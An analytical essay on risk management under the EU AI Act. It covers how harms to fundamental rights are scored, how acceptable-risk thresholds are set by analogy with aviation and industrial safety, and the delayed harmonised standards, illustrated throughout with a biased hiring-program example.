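Official guidance doesn't yet resolve these difficulties. AESIA's *Risk management guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, works through the example of a system that recommends employees for promotion. Under its method, providers list the system's components, then the threats to each component, then the resulting risks. One entry lists training data as the component, over- or under-representation of a group as the threat, and discrimination between employees as the risk. This identifies a cause and a harm, but not which employees are affected, how often, or compared with what. Starting from components also makes it easy to overlook harms that arise from the interaction between the program and the people using it.

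### Scoring an infringement of a right

Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, which does not cover the loss of a job interview. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, found no precedent in product laws of this type for protecting fundamental rights alongside health and safety. Engineers can rank injuries from a bruise to death but have no similar scale for unequal treatment.

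Money does not provide a common unit for comparing harms to fundamental rights. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the Commission concluded in its 2021 impact assessment for the Act that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in monetary terms. Courts sometimes award damages for individual violations, as when one EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data to a country outside the EU. But it is still hard to say how many such transfers would be as bad as one discriminatory rejection.

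*Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) reviews objections from legal scholars who think the whole exercise is a mistake. Mireille Hildebrandt argues that a violation of a right does not depend on harm. An employer that rejects a woman because of her sex has violated her right to equal treatment even if she finds a better job the next day. On this view a right is either violated or not, so it makes no sense to score a violation "3 out of 5". Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave regard rights as moral boundaries, not as assets that someone can lose in measurable amounts. Another worry is that the bias towards measurable harms that Kaminski described could lead assessors to neglect privacy or free expression.

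Malgieri and Santos reply that a violation may be a yes-or-no matter, but an interference with a right comes in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life, filming them there interferes more, and filming them through their living-room window much more. European courts already make such comparisons. When the EU's Court of Justice decides whether a government may limit a right, it considers how serious the interference is and whether the public interest is important enough to justify it.

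This reply is convincing where the law itself weighs one interest against another, but less so elsewhere. Meding explains that EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An employer can justify indirect discrimination with a legitimate aim and appropriate means, so the size of the disadvantage matters. A low score for direct discrimination should not reassure anyone. In practice, a court also measures an interference after hearing both sides, whereas a provider does so in advance, for its own product.

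Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, proposes a method that avoids some of these problems. Experts list the rights that a system could affect and rate each right separately on four variables:

- the probability of adverse consequences
- the exposure, meaning how much of the group at risk the system could affect
- the gravity of the harm to the right
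- the effort needed to overcome the harm and reverse it

Experts combine probability and exposure into likelihood, and gravity and effort into severity. A final table combines likelihood and severity into a rating of low, medium, high or very high. Mantelero prefers four levels because assessors then have no middle one to choose, and he uses words because numbers would suggest false precision. He does not add up the ratings for different rights, since good data protection cannot make up for a credit-scoring system that discriminates. Experts consider competing interests only after they have rated each right.

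For the hiring program, experts might rate gravity as high, because people lose a chance to earn a living. They might rate effort as very high, because rejected applicants rarely learn that the program made a mistake and so cannot challenge it. Exposure would also be very high, since the program scores every qualified applicant. The method leaves experts to decide whether a 5% probability of wrongful rejection is low or medium, and the final rating may depend on that decision.

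Mantelero criticizes other methods persuasively. Canada's scoring tool for government algorithms gives effects on fundamental rights at most 20 of the 126 points in its main impact score. An early proposal for HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method, sorts harms by the number of people affected, and its lowest band runs from 1 to 10,000. A health system that discriminated against all 5,000 people with a rare disease would fall into that band, and so would the hiring program's 1,500 wrongful rejections. Mantelero would use the share of the affected group instead. This is an improvement, but a share alone doesn't show whether the group has ten members or ten million, so a good risk statement gives both the share and the number of people.

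AESIA scores risk numerically. In its example, a provider rates discriminatory promotion at 3 out of 3 for probability and 3 out of 5 for impact, multiplies them to get 9 out of 15, and compares the result with its own limit of 4. The agency calls the assessment "qualitative and subjective" and does not claim numerical accuracy. But multiplying the ratings treats them as quantities, when they are only ranks. An unlikely harm with a high impact and a probable harm with a low impact both score 4, and nothing in the scale justifies treating them as equal.

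Malgieri and Santos also criticise Mantelero's method for breaking gravity down into intensity, consequences and duration without explaining how to assess them. They suggest looking at how seriously the law treats the infringement, how severe it seems to the individuals, groups and society concerned, and how it affects people's lives. This gives assessors more guidance, but they still rate each factor as low, medium or high and then judge the case as a whole.

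Mantelero led a project for Catalonia's data protection authority that tried his approach on four real cases, including one in the management of workers. Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025) reports that people with a suitable background could complete a first round with limited effort. The Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have since adopted the model, according to the Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025). So organisations can use the method, but none of this shows that two teams would give the same system the same rating, as two laboratories should when they test the same toy. A single team could reasonably use it to compare two versions of a program, but an outside assessor would find it much harder to use a rating of "medium" to check the provider's work.

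### One hiring risk, stated three ways

Even a harm that people can count leaves room for choice. The 1,500 wrongful rejections are 1.5% of all 100,000 applications and 5% of the 30,000 qualified applicants. Now suppose that 24,000 of the qualified applicants belong to one group and 6,000 to another, and that the program wrongly rejects 4% of the larger group and 9% of the smaller one. That makes 960 and 540 people, or 1,500 in total. The three ways of stating the risk respond differently when something changes:

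| | Wrongful rejections | Share of all applications | Share of qualified applicants | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 1,500 | 1.5% | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| 100,000 more unqualified people apply | 1,500 | 0.75% | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| Both groups' rates halve | 750 | 0.75% | 2.5% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Rates become equal, total stays the same | 1,500 | 1.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
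| Larger group's rate rises to match | 2,700 | 2.7% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

To check the 1.5% figure, an assessor can take a random sample of all applications and count the wrongful rejections. The 70,000 unqualified applicants keep this figure low because they count towards the total but can't be wrongly rejected. Even a program that rejected everybody would wrongly reject only 30% of applications. The obvious remedy for a bad result is to make the program more accurate overall, but the employer could also halve the figure by advertising more widely and attracting another 100,000 unqualified people, without helping any of the 1,500 qualified applicants who were rejected.

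Checking the 5% figure requires a test that focuses on qualified people, including those the program rejected. Experts have to judge the applications without seeing the program's scores, which might influence them. If the program rejects too many qualified people, the employer can lower the cut-off or ask recruiters to read the applications just below it. Either remedy takes more staff time, since recruiters will also have to read more applications from unqualified people.

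To compare 4% with 9%, the assessor also needs to know each applicant's group and have enough qualified applicants from the smaller group to measure its rate. Lowering the cut-off might halve both rates and still leave the smaller group's rate more than twice as high. To narrow that gap, the provider would have to find out what lowers the smaller group's scores, perhaps a penalty for career breaks, and then change the program or its training data. If the groups are women and men, the employer may also have to justify the difference under the law on indirect discrimination, a problem the 5% figure would not reveal.

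An assessor needs the rate of wrongful rejections and the number of people for each group. The gap between the groups alone is not enough, because a provider could close it by making the program worse for the larger group, which would add 1,200 wrongful rejections and help nobody.

Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand. The metrics must suit the system's intended purpose, but the article does not name them. A provider could report only the 1.5% without saying anything false.

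## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

An assessor can certify that a system is safe only if someone has already decided how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the provider of the hiring program reports that it wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants in the larger group and 9% in the smaller one. The assessor can check both figures, but needs a maximum error rate to decide whether the program passes. It passes if the maximum for each group is 10% and fails if it is 5%.

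Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures, and engineers compare it with the tolerable risk. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), part of the international standard IEC 61508, defines tolerable risk as the risk people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". Engineers can measure residual risk, but they can't determine society's values by testing a product. Aviation and heavy industry found other ways to decide how much risk is tolerable.

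### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

In aviation, the worse a failure's effects, the less often it may happen. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's guidance for aircraft makers, attaches rough numbers to this principle:

| Class of failure | Typical effect on passengers | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
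| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to the Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that problems with aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They reasoned that all the systems on a new aircraft together should cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. But nobody could check a design against that total without analysing every system and adding up the results. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of the total:

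10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

In JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance for Europe, the aviation authorities openly called the figure of 100 an arbitrary assumption.

If a type of aircraft has 1,000 planes that each fly 60,000 hours, a failure exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever happening to any of them. This fits the FAA's description of such a failure as one that nobody expects during the whole working life of all aircraft of one type.

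The regulators could set a limit like this because they had accident records, and designs changed slowly enough for those records to remain relevant. Everyone could also agree on whether an aircraft had crashed and how long it had flown. The Concorde figures began as a guess, but the FAA has kept them because aircraft built under them have proved acceptably safe in service.

The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer that calculates the failure's probability as one in a billion still does not comply if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

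### Safety integrity levels and reasonable practicability

IEC 61508 applies to electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a control that opens a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Its four safety integrity levels indicate how reliably a safety function must work. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, level 1 means failing between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed, and each further level is ten times stricter. Nobody may claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 for a single system, because the IEC believes fairly complex systems cannot currently do better.

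The standard does not specify which level a particular function needs. Engineers work that out from the tolerable risk, which they have to get from another source. One is *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains how it makes decisions. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every ten years, and an explosion would kill 50 people. The valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which is within level 2.

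The 5,000-year figure came from a political decision. The HSE based its criterion on the risk that people living near the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, already faced. Parliament discussed reports on that risk, and after some improvements ministers judged it just tolerable.

For risks to individuals, the HSE uses two limits. The upper limit is a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. A risk above it is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits. The lower limit is 1 in a million, below which the HSE usually asks for nothing more unless a reasonable precaution is available. Between the two limits, whoever creates the risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means taking every further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

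The HSE's approach combines three ways of limiting risk, each of which regulators have also used separately. Capping the risk to any one person protects each individual, but can make regulators plan for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits avoids waste, but sets no limit on the risk one person may have to bear. Requiring state-of-the-art technology ignores cost, and would force a furniture workshop to be as clean as a medicine factory.

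The upper limits rarely matter in practice. Even in farming, forestry and fishing on land, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 around the year 2000. Public concern often matters more than the average risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for adventure activity companies, although few people had died in such activities before. The HSE therefore calls its figures guidelines and says setting them takes a lot of deliberation and negotiation.

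### "Judged to be acceptable"

The AI Act uses the idea of residual risk without any such figures. Under Article 9(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". The provision doesn't specify who judges. Since the provider must manage the risk, it judges first. An authority can disagree later, but the Act doesn't give it a level to enforce either.

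The provider has to consider the overall risk because many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If the imaginary fleet had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, it could expect about six catastrophes over its lifetime. Aviation regulators can add these risks because all of them are measured in catastrophes per flight hour. The provider of a hiring program would have to combine different kinds of harm, such as wrongful rejections and leaks of applicants' personal data, and Article 9 gives no method for doing so.

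The paragraph also requires the provider to work in a set order, first eliminating or reducing risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then controlling the risks it cannot eliminate, and then giving deployers information and, where appropriate, training. These steps govern the provider's effort, but a system can still be too dangerous to sell after its provider has done everything feasible. Somebody has to know how much risk is acceptable to reach that conclusion.

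European legislators considered wording that would have given more guidance. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, compared the drafts while negotiations were still to come. The table adds the final text:

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
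| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Outside experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved "when relevant" | Not mentioned |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the rule now in Article 9(3) that limits the risks covered to those a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. The Omnibus of July 2026 left all of this unchanged.

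### How far a provider has to go

The choice between these phrases has caused trouble before. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the Commission's 2021 wording closely followed medical device law, which also requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". But that law adds that they need not do so if it would worsen the balance between benefit and risk, and the Commission left out this qualification. In 2010, the Commission had objected to a medical device standard that let manufacturers consider costs. After the standard changed, notified bodies complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

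Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that such a strict rule works badly even for people who want caution. A provider can always add another safeguard but has to stop somewhere, and it will stop without explaining why. They prefer negligence law's approach, which considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of 5 kilometres per hour would prevent many deaths, but few people would consider it reasonable.

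The different readings lead to quite different results for the hiring program. Taken literally, technical feasibility requires too much, because the provider could eliminate wrongful rejections by passing everybody. A state-of-the-art reading could require very little. If competing programs have a similar gap between groups, the provider can argue that 4% against 9% is acceptable because good programs currently do no better.

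Weighing costs gives a more useful answer. Suppose recruiters could halve both error rates by reading the 10,000 applications just below the cut-off, at €5 each. This would cost €50,000 and prevent the wrongful rejection of 750 qualified applicants, or about €67 per person. Under a plain cost-benefit test, someone has to decide whether a fair chance at a job is worth €67, whereas under ALARP the recruiters should read the applications unless that cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which would be hard to argue. The provider could make this easy by having the program send those applications to a recruiter. But the error rates would still be 2% and 4.5%, and if no further precaution is practicable, ALARP alone does not determine whether an employer may use the program. The HSE has an upper limit on risk for such cases.

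Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP as a compromise for the Act, partly because it resolves doubts in favour of caution. They warned that "technically feasible" would be workable only if other words in Article 9 softened it. Some softening words survived, such as "reasonably" in Article 9(3), but the most explicit wording Parliament proposed did not. Legal scholars still disagree about how far a provider may weigh costs and benefits.

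### What the draft standard leaves open

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard for risk management (prEN 18228), "does not specify acceptable risk levels", although some might expect technical standards to supply the levels missing from the law. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk and makes them responsible for evaluating whether the residual risks are acceptable. They must take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft equates with what people currently accept as good practice.

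The draft does make management responsible for a policy on setting the criteria, and it has separate processes for individual residual risks and for the overall risk. Two annexes cover criteria for interferences with fundamental rights and the evidence behind the criteria, but both are informative, meaning they contain guidance, not requirements. The text may still change, since it was open for comment in Germany until 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards body.

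A criterion is objective if any competent assessor can check it, which is a weaker requirement than it sounds. The criterion "no group's rate of wrongful rejection may exceed 10%" is objective, and the hiring program meets it, but so would a program that wrongly rejected 1% of one group and 9.9% of the other. A provider could support the criterion with data on what existing programs achieve, but those data would not show that applicants ought to accept it.

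General standards normally leave the acceptable level of risk open, as IEC 61508 does. The IEC expected committees for particular products and industries to build on its framework, and a committee for hiring software could set a maximum rate for every group and a maximum gap between groups. This would solve the assessor's problem, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy to set such limits. The members of these bodies come mostly from industry, have little experience with human rights and give outsiders little chance to take part. Unlike a committee choosing the diameter of a test cylinder, one that accepted 9% would be deciding how much unequal treatment job applicants have to tolerate.

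### Whether providers should set their own limits

Defenders of the Act's approach can argue that providers know their systems best. The provider of the hiring program knows how the program scores career breaks, what changing this would cost and whether the change would harm someone else. An official without that knowledge might choose a limit that no program can meet, or one that every program already meets.

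A provider's knowledge of its system is a good reason to let it estimate the risk and propose measures, but does not entitle it to decide how much risk other people should bear. In aviation, the manufacturer calculates the probability of each failure, and the regulator sets the maximum acceptable probability. The HSE's upper limit on risk is ten times stricter for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, than for workers. Job applicants are closer to the public, because they did not choose the program and may gain nothing from it.

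Providers also have money at stake. If two providers had identical hiring programs and chose limits of 5% and 10%, the one with the stricter limit would have to keep its program off the market while the other sold its own. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept so as not to fall behind OpenAI. They concede that Google's earlier level may have been too cautious. But a competitor's success is not evidence that the new level is right. The same worry applies to the capability thresholds that developers of the most advanced models set for themselves.

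### Whether a sound process is enough

A more persuasive reply is that nobody needs to put a number on the risk if the process is sound, and practice in mature industries partly supports this. The JAA considered it infeasible to assess how many errors remain in software, so aircraft makers instead follow a controlled development process, which is more rigorous where a failure would be worse. The IEC accepts that engineers generally cannot put a probability on design faults, and it lets a manufacturer claim that a safety function meets its target if the manufacturer has met all the standard's requirements. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests for evacuation equipment rather than probabilities, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. The HSE starts from established good practice whatever the estimated risk, and finds that this is enough in most cases.

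These examples matter for AI because a learned program's mistakes are more like design faults than worn-out parts. A second valve helps if the first one jams, but a second copy of the hiring program would give the same low scores to the same people.

So a safety standard need not be a number. In all of these examples, however, regulators or standards committees, not the manufacturer, decided which precautions were good enough, and they could draw on experience of what those precautions achieve. There is no comparable experience with Article 9. A provider could identify every hazard, consult experts, document each decision and still have a program that wrongly rejects 9% of one group, because following these steps does not guarantee any particular error rate. An assessor could truthfully certify that the provider had followed them. That certification would have some value, since a careful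 provider will probably find more problems than a careless one, but it would not establish that the program is safe enough.

### Who could accept 4% against 9%

The provider can decide to sell the program, but neither it nor the employer has the authority to accept the gap on the applicants' behalf. The employer may also have to justify the gap under the law on indirect discrimination, and it cannot do so just by pointing to the provider's risk file.

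A court can decide whether the employer has justified the gap, but someone has to sue first, and the ruling may depend on what else that employer could have done. A market surveillance authority could act without a lawsuit, but it would first have to adopt its own limit, and authorities in other member states might choose different ones.

A limit for all hiring programs therefore has to come from a public body that can represent applicants as well as companies. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote a European Commission paper from 2000 that called judging acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility". They want a regulator such as the EU's AI Office to help write guidance on acceptable risk, together with the people affected. The guidance could start from how often human recruiters make the same mistakes, much as people compare self-driving cars with human drivers. The first limit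 could be as rough as the assumption of 100 failures for the Concorde, as long as employers regularly had experts review a sample of rejected applications. The regulator would need records of those reviews to find out if it had set the limit too high.

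## Finding a standard to assess against

A provider would normally look to a harmonised standard to learn how to meet the AI Act's general requirements. The first one for the Act took effect in October 2026 and covers how a provider runs its organisation. The provider of the hiring program still has no harmonised standards for the program's accuracy, data or human oversight, more than three years after the Commission asked for them.

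### How a harmonised standard is made

A harmonised standard normally goes through six stages:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover, and they accept it.
2. A committee drafts the text. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Its experts come from more than 20 countries and join through their national standards bodies.
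3. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on the draft.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard, meaning that it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity then begins.

In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials observe JTC 21's work. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote. The Commission considers the technical content a matter for the standards bodies and says it has no power to interfere as long as the standard follows the law. Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it falls short, and the Commission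 can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission reviews the AI standards with a checklist that it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Requirements must be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and other people must be able to reproduce the tests. A standard should also avoid interpreting the law. These criteria will be hard to meet together for Article 15, which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A committee that sets a maximum error rate for hiring programs is interpreting "appropriate", but if it sets none, the provider has to choose.

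### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, so JTC 21 began writing standards while the AI Act was still a proposal whose text could change. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the committee missed its first deadline of April 2025. The Commission revised the request that June and extended the deadline to August 2025, which the committee also missed. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation about JTC 21's work, puts the second deadline in August 2026 instead. Only one of the main standards was ready by August 2026, so the others were late under either date.

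The presentation attributes the delay to the technical difficulty of the work, the need for consensus and the many participants who had never drafted a standard. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that members often struggled to agree even on which standards to write and what each should cover. Two months before the first deadline, a dozen EU officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

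On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later they adopted a fast track, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well.

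If a standard on the fast track skips the vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A trade union could therefore point out a fault in a draft, and the standard could still be published without a fix. CEN-CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and the working groups can still comment before the enquiry starts. The boards wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026, but in October all except one were still in development.

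By then legislators had already postponed the rules. Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The rules for the uses in Annex III moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the European Union says it postponed the rules partly because the standards were late and partly because member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires.

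Companies fairly complained that they had legal duties but no agreed way to show they had met them. But under the 1985 rules, certifiers should be able to apply essential requirements even without a standard. If the AI Act's requirements had met that condition, late standards would have been a much weaker reason to delay the law, so the postponement suggests that they don't meet it. The delay also leaves job applicants without these protections for another sixteen months.

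### The standards so far

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on Luxembourg's official standards portal, lists the main documents as of July 2026. The table matches them to the Act's requirements and adds later developments. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Requirement | Standard | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | In public enquiry |
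| Data (Article 10) | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | No general standard on the July list; prEN 18281 covers the accuracy of computer vision | In development |
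| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | In development |

The entry for accuracy and robustness is the most worrying, because an assessor would check the hiring program's error rates under Article 15. An earlier Portail Qualité sheet did list a general standard on both subjects, the second part of prEN 18229. The July list covers only major standards, so the committee may be continuing that work under another number.

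Even the finished standards will probably not contain error rates. The Joint Research Centre, which set out what each standard should contain, accepts that a standard may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants the standards to give clear criteria for choosing these measures and thresholds and to require evidence that the choice suits the system. Similarly, for human oversight, it wants a standard to specify how to select and test a safeguard but let the provider choose which one to use. For logging, it thinks a common minimum is possible, including timestamps, software versions and users' decisions.

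This is reasonable for a standard that has to fit both a hiring program and one that reads X-rays, since no single error rate could suit both. The Joint Research Centre expects more specific standards to fill in some of the detail, but its examples, computer vision and language processing, are organised by technique. A program that ranks CVs and one that drafts holiday itineraries both process language, but an error in the first does far more damage. The hiring program needs a standard for hiring, and the July list does not include one.

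The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It refers providers of these models to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

### What EN 18286 requires

CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The standard sets requirements for a quality management system and is meant mainly for providers of high-risk AI in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as a way to show conformity with Article 17 in particular.

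CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, shows what this involves. The provider of the hiring program would have to:

- identify the legal requirements that apply to it and write a strategy for meeting them
- adopt a quality policy and decide who is responsible for what
- provide enough resources and competent staff
- divide the program's life into stages, with procedures for design, testing, data management and documentation
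- control its suppliers and any changes to the program
- monitor the program after release, report serious incidents and deal with any failure to meet the requirements
- review the whole arrangement and improve it

These duties follow Article 17 fairly closely. That article also requires a quality management system to include the risk management in Article 9, the monitoring in Article 72 and the incident reporting in Article 73. But following EN 18286 does not create a presumption that the hiring program is accurate enough under Article 15.

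The draft defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. A provider therefore has to organise itself to meet the requirements for accuracy, data and oversight, but look elsewhere to find out what meeting them involves. The draft has an annex on how it relates to the other harmonised standards, but the committee has not finished those standards.

Suppose two companies sell hiring programs and both follow EN 18286. Each tests every release, records the error rates for each group of applicants and has a manager approve the results. The first company finds that its program wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants in the larger group and 9% in the smaller one, judges this acceptable under its own criteria and releases the program. The second finds the same gap, traces it to a penalty for career breaks and removes the penalty. Both companies could conform to the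 standard. A third company could have the most accurate program of the three and still not conform because it kept no records.

The Commission's own checklist points to the same weakness. Under it, standards should set requirements for a product's design and properties and avoid requirements for a company's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 has a clause on competence and another on resources. The committee could hardly have avoided this, since Article 17 regulates how the provider is organised. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is still of a kind that the Commission usually discourages in product law.

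The standard is useful, but CEN-CENELEC's claim that "this standard changes everything" is therefore too strong. *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) argues that the standard helps consumers by turning legal requirements into processes that somebody can verify. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped to write the standard. If the first company in the example had no testing procedure, nobody might ever learn about the 9%. With one, an authority can ask for the test results and the manager's reasons.

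An annex also covers consulting people whose fundamental rights the system may affect. A provider could use it to ask job applicants what they think of a 9% error rate. But the annex is informative, so a provider can ignore it and still conform.

### Why international standards were not enough

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed when JTC 21 was writing EN 18286. Published in 2023, it sets out how an organisation should govern its development or use of AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation follows it. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, finding "foundational differences" in what the two texts mean by risk and in what their management systems are for.

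In management standards of this kind, risk usually means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk in terms of harm, including harm to people outside the organisation. A hiring program that wrongly rejects 1,500 people may pose little risk in the first sense, because most of them will never find out and so will never sue. An organisation could manage its own risks competently while giving these applicants little attention. It could make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, but their protection would then depend on its choice.

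The Joint Research Centre makes the same criticism of international AI standards in general, and has other objections. Many of the standards concern the organisation that uses AI rather than the AI product. Some contain only guidance, and a provider cannot gain a presumption of conformity by following recommendations. The standards also fail to cover many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. In 2024 JTC 21 turned down joint drafting with ISO/IEC on risk management and trustworthiness, which ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) attributes to the particular European context.

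Writing separate European standards takes time and may leave a company that sells worldwide with two sets of procedures. The committee has tried to limit this duplication by including tables in the draft of EN 18286 that match its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. A company with either certificate can then see what it still has to do. The Joint Research Centre thought that ISO/IEC's work on transparency could be a solid foundation. International standards seem to work best where they supply a vocabulary or a list of things to record. They are less helpful for deciding whose interests to protect, a political choice the EU made in the Act.

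### Assessing a system without a standard

As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write common specifications, which are technical requirements that give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It may do so if, for example, the standards bodies deliver late or their standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, provided that no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. A provider that does not follow common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

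The standards bodies have delivered late, but in February 2026 the European Commission said it was not planning any common specifications. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its reluctance is understandable, because its officials would need the same technical knowledge that JTC 21 has struggled to assemble, and announcing a rival text might discourage the volunteers who are finishing the first one. However, common specifications would let a public body decide the maximum error rate in hiring, an advantage the Commission did not discuss.

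A provider can prepare for the high-risk rules without any standard. Once the rules apply, it can still put its system on the market without one, but its technical documentation must describe how it met each requirement and which other standards it used. The provider of the hiring program could follow EN 18286 for its organisation, use the draft standards on risk management and bias as the best available guide, and choose its own measures of accuracy. It would be wise to report error rates for each group, since a later standard may well require them.

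The drawback is legal uncertainty. The European Commission explains that under a presumption of conformity, the authorities have to prove that a system does not conform. Without it, a provider has to make its own case, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Two careful providers may also choose different measures, so customers cannot compare their programs. A provider that follows a draft standard may have to repeat its tests when the final text appears.

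### Whether private committees should settle questions of rights

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the AI Act would happen in standards bodies. Those bodies are private, and companies can afford to send more people to their meetings than charities can. Most providers will want the presumption of conformity, so a committee that chooses a way to measure bias is in practice choosing it for most companies.

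Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, took a similar argument to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It complained that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its members' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. It also wanted rules on balanced membership, like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

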